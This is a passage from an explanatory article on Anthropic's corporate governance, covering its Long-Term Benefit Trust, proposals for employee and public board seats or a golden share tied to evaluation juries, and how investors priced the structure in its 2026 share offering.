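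Another worry is whether the trustees have enough expertise in AI safety. Anthropic intends them to have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trust was well represented in foreign policy and economic disruption but had less expertise on losing control of AI. Mowshowitz still regards it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees may be very good at spotting a conflict of interest, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

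Critics are therefore right that insiders keep most of the power, but the structures still have some value. Anthropic's founders have given up less than the formal terms suggest, because much of the power they placed beyond investors' reach would otherwise have gone to investors. The control the founders lost had a small or even negative value to them (*C*). They may have gained more security against shareholders than they lost to the trust.

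A structure that nobody could change would also have dangers. Trustees might choose poor successors for decades, or a rule that made sense in 2026 might later block an important safety measure. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, its charter would still require directors to follow the provisions on public benefit if someone outside the mission obtained the trust's share. But if a company has the flexibility to repair a bad trust, it may also be able to remove a good one.

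A delay could separate these two cases fairly well. If any change to the trust's powers took effect two years after the founders and employees approved it, they could still replace the trust if it was failing, but they couldn't remove it in time to release a particular model over its objections.

### Seats for employees and the public

The Collective Intelligence Project would give people beyond the founders and investors a formal role. It points to German codetermination, in which employees elect some members of a company's supervisory board. At most of Germany's largest companies they elect half, though shareholders can normally secure the chair, who breaks ties. The project also cites the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021.

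Employees know things that outside trustees don't, such as whether managers rushed a safety test. They are also hard to ignore because the company can't build models without them. But OpenAI's employees used this power to bring back Altman, and they had a lot of money at stake. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that large financial rewards may stop employees from acting in the public interest. It wants representation to cover a wide range of workers, including support staff and product testers, not only elite engineers.

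For the public, the project suggests a council of experts and ordinary people, with rotating membership. The council could have a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does, or a seat on the company's board. A seat's power depends on who gives it up. The table shows what would happen on Anthropic's seven-member board if the trust's directors always voted as one bloc and the founders' directors as another.

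| Who gives up a seat | Trust's directors | Founders' directors | Public director | When the public director's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 3 | 0 | Never |
| The founders | 4 | 2 | 1 | Never |
| The trust | 3 | 3 | 1 | Whenever the trust's and founders' directors disagree |

The founders would lose little by giving the public one of their three board seats, since their directors already can't outvote the trust's four. The seat would still have some value, because the public director would hear confidential discussions and could argue with the others. If the trust gave up a seat instead, it would lose its majority, and the public director would often decide the outcome. That could make a risky release more likely if the public were more eager for the new model than the trustees were.

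A public director would also owe legal duties to the company, and so couldn't simply carry out the council's instructions. A golden share would avoid this problem by giving an outside organisation the right to block specified decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed an agreed test. A company might accept a golden share more readily than a director with a say in everything, because it would give up control over only one kind of decision.

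Somebody would still have to decide whether the company had crossed the line. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes evaluation juries of experts, who would score how serious a test result was. A company could let the holder of the golden share stop a release whenever a jury's score passed a published threshold. The charter could make this right hard to reverse by requiring the holder's consent to change it.

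Anthropic could also let outsiders appoint some members of its existing trust without changing the rest of its structure. For example, a citizens' assembly and a scientific academy could each appoint one of the five trustees. The other three would keep their majority, but they could no longer choose all of their colleagues, and the public would have someone on the trust whom those three hadn't chosen.

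### What investors charged for it

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against a public purpose could lead some investors to discount its stock. Any such discount didn't prevent a very successful sale. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, some of them from existing shareholders, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That total includes the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, which they used in full. Seven technology companies spent another $26 billion on non-voting stock. The shares ended 20 November at $88.91, 7% above the offer price.

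Investors had already shown that they will accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of share outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping the votes, so the figures don't show that founder control raises returns.

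Nobody can tell from the sale price alone what Anthropic's shares would also have fetched without the trust. If buyers would have paid 5% more, Anthropic gave up about $4.6 billion on the shares it sold. A rational discount might be even smaller. If investors saw a 10% chance that the trust's directors would one day block a release and reduce the company's value by 20%, they should have paid only 2% less, which is well within the stock's movement in its first two days.

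Buyers may have accepted the trust so easily because they thought it would protect a valuable reputation. They may equally have doubted that it would ever get in their way, in which case they accepted it partly because it bound Anthropic so little. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about twelvefold in a year, and demand for its shares could have hidden either view.

The Collective Intelligence Project thinks investors' wariness of purpose trusts is a minor problem for an established company like Anthropic but could be a burden for a new one. Timing also matters. Anthropic created its trust years before the public could buy its shares, so every buyer on the stock market had at least some warning. A listed company that gave outsiders a veto today would be taking some control from shareholders who hadn't agreed to it, and they might sell their shares or sue.
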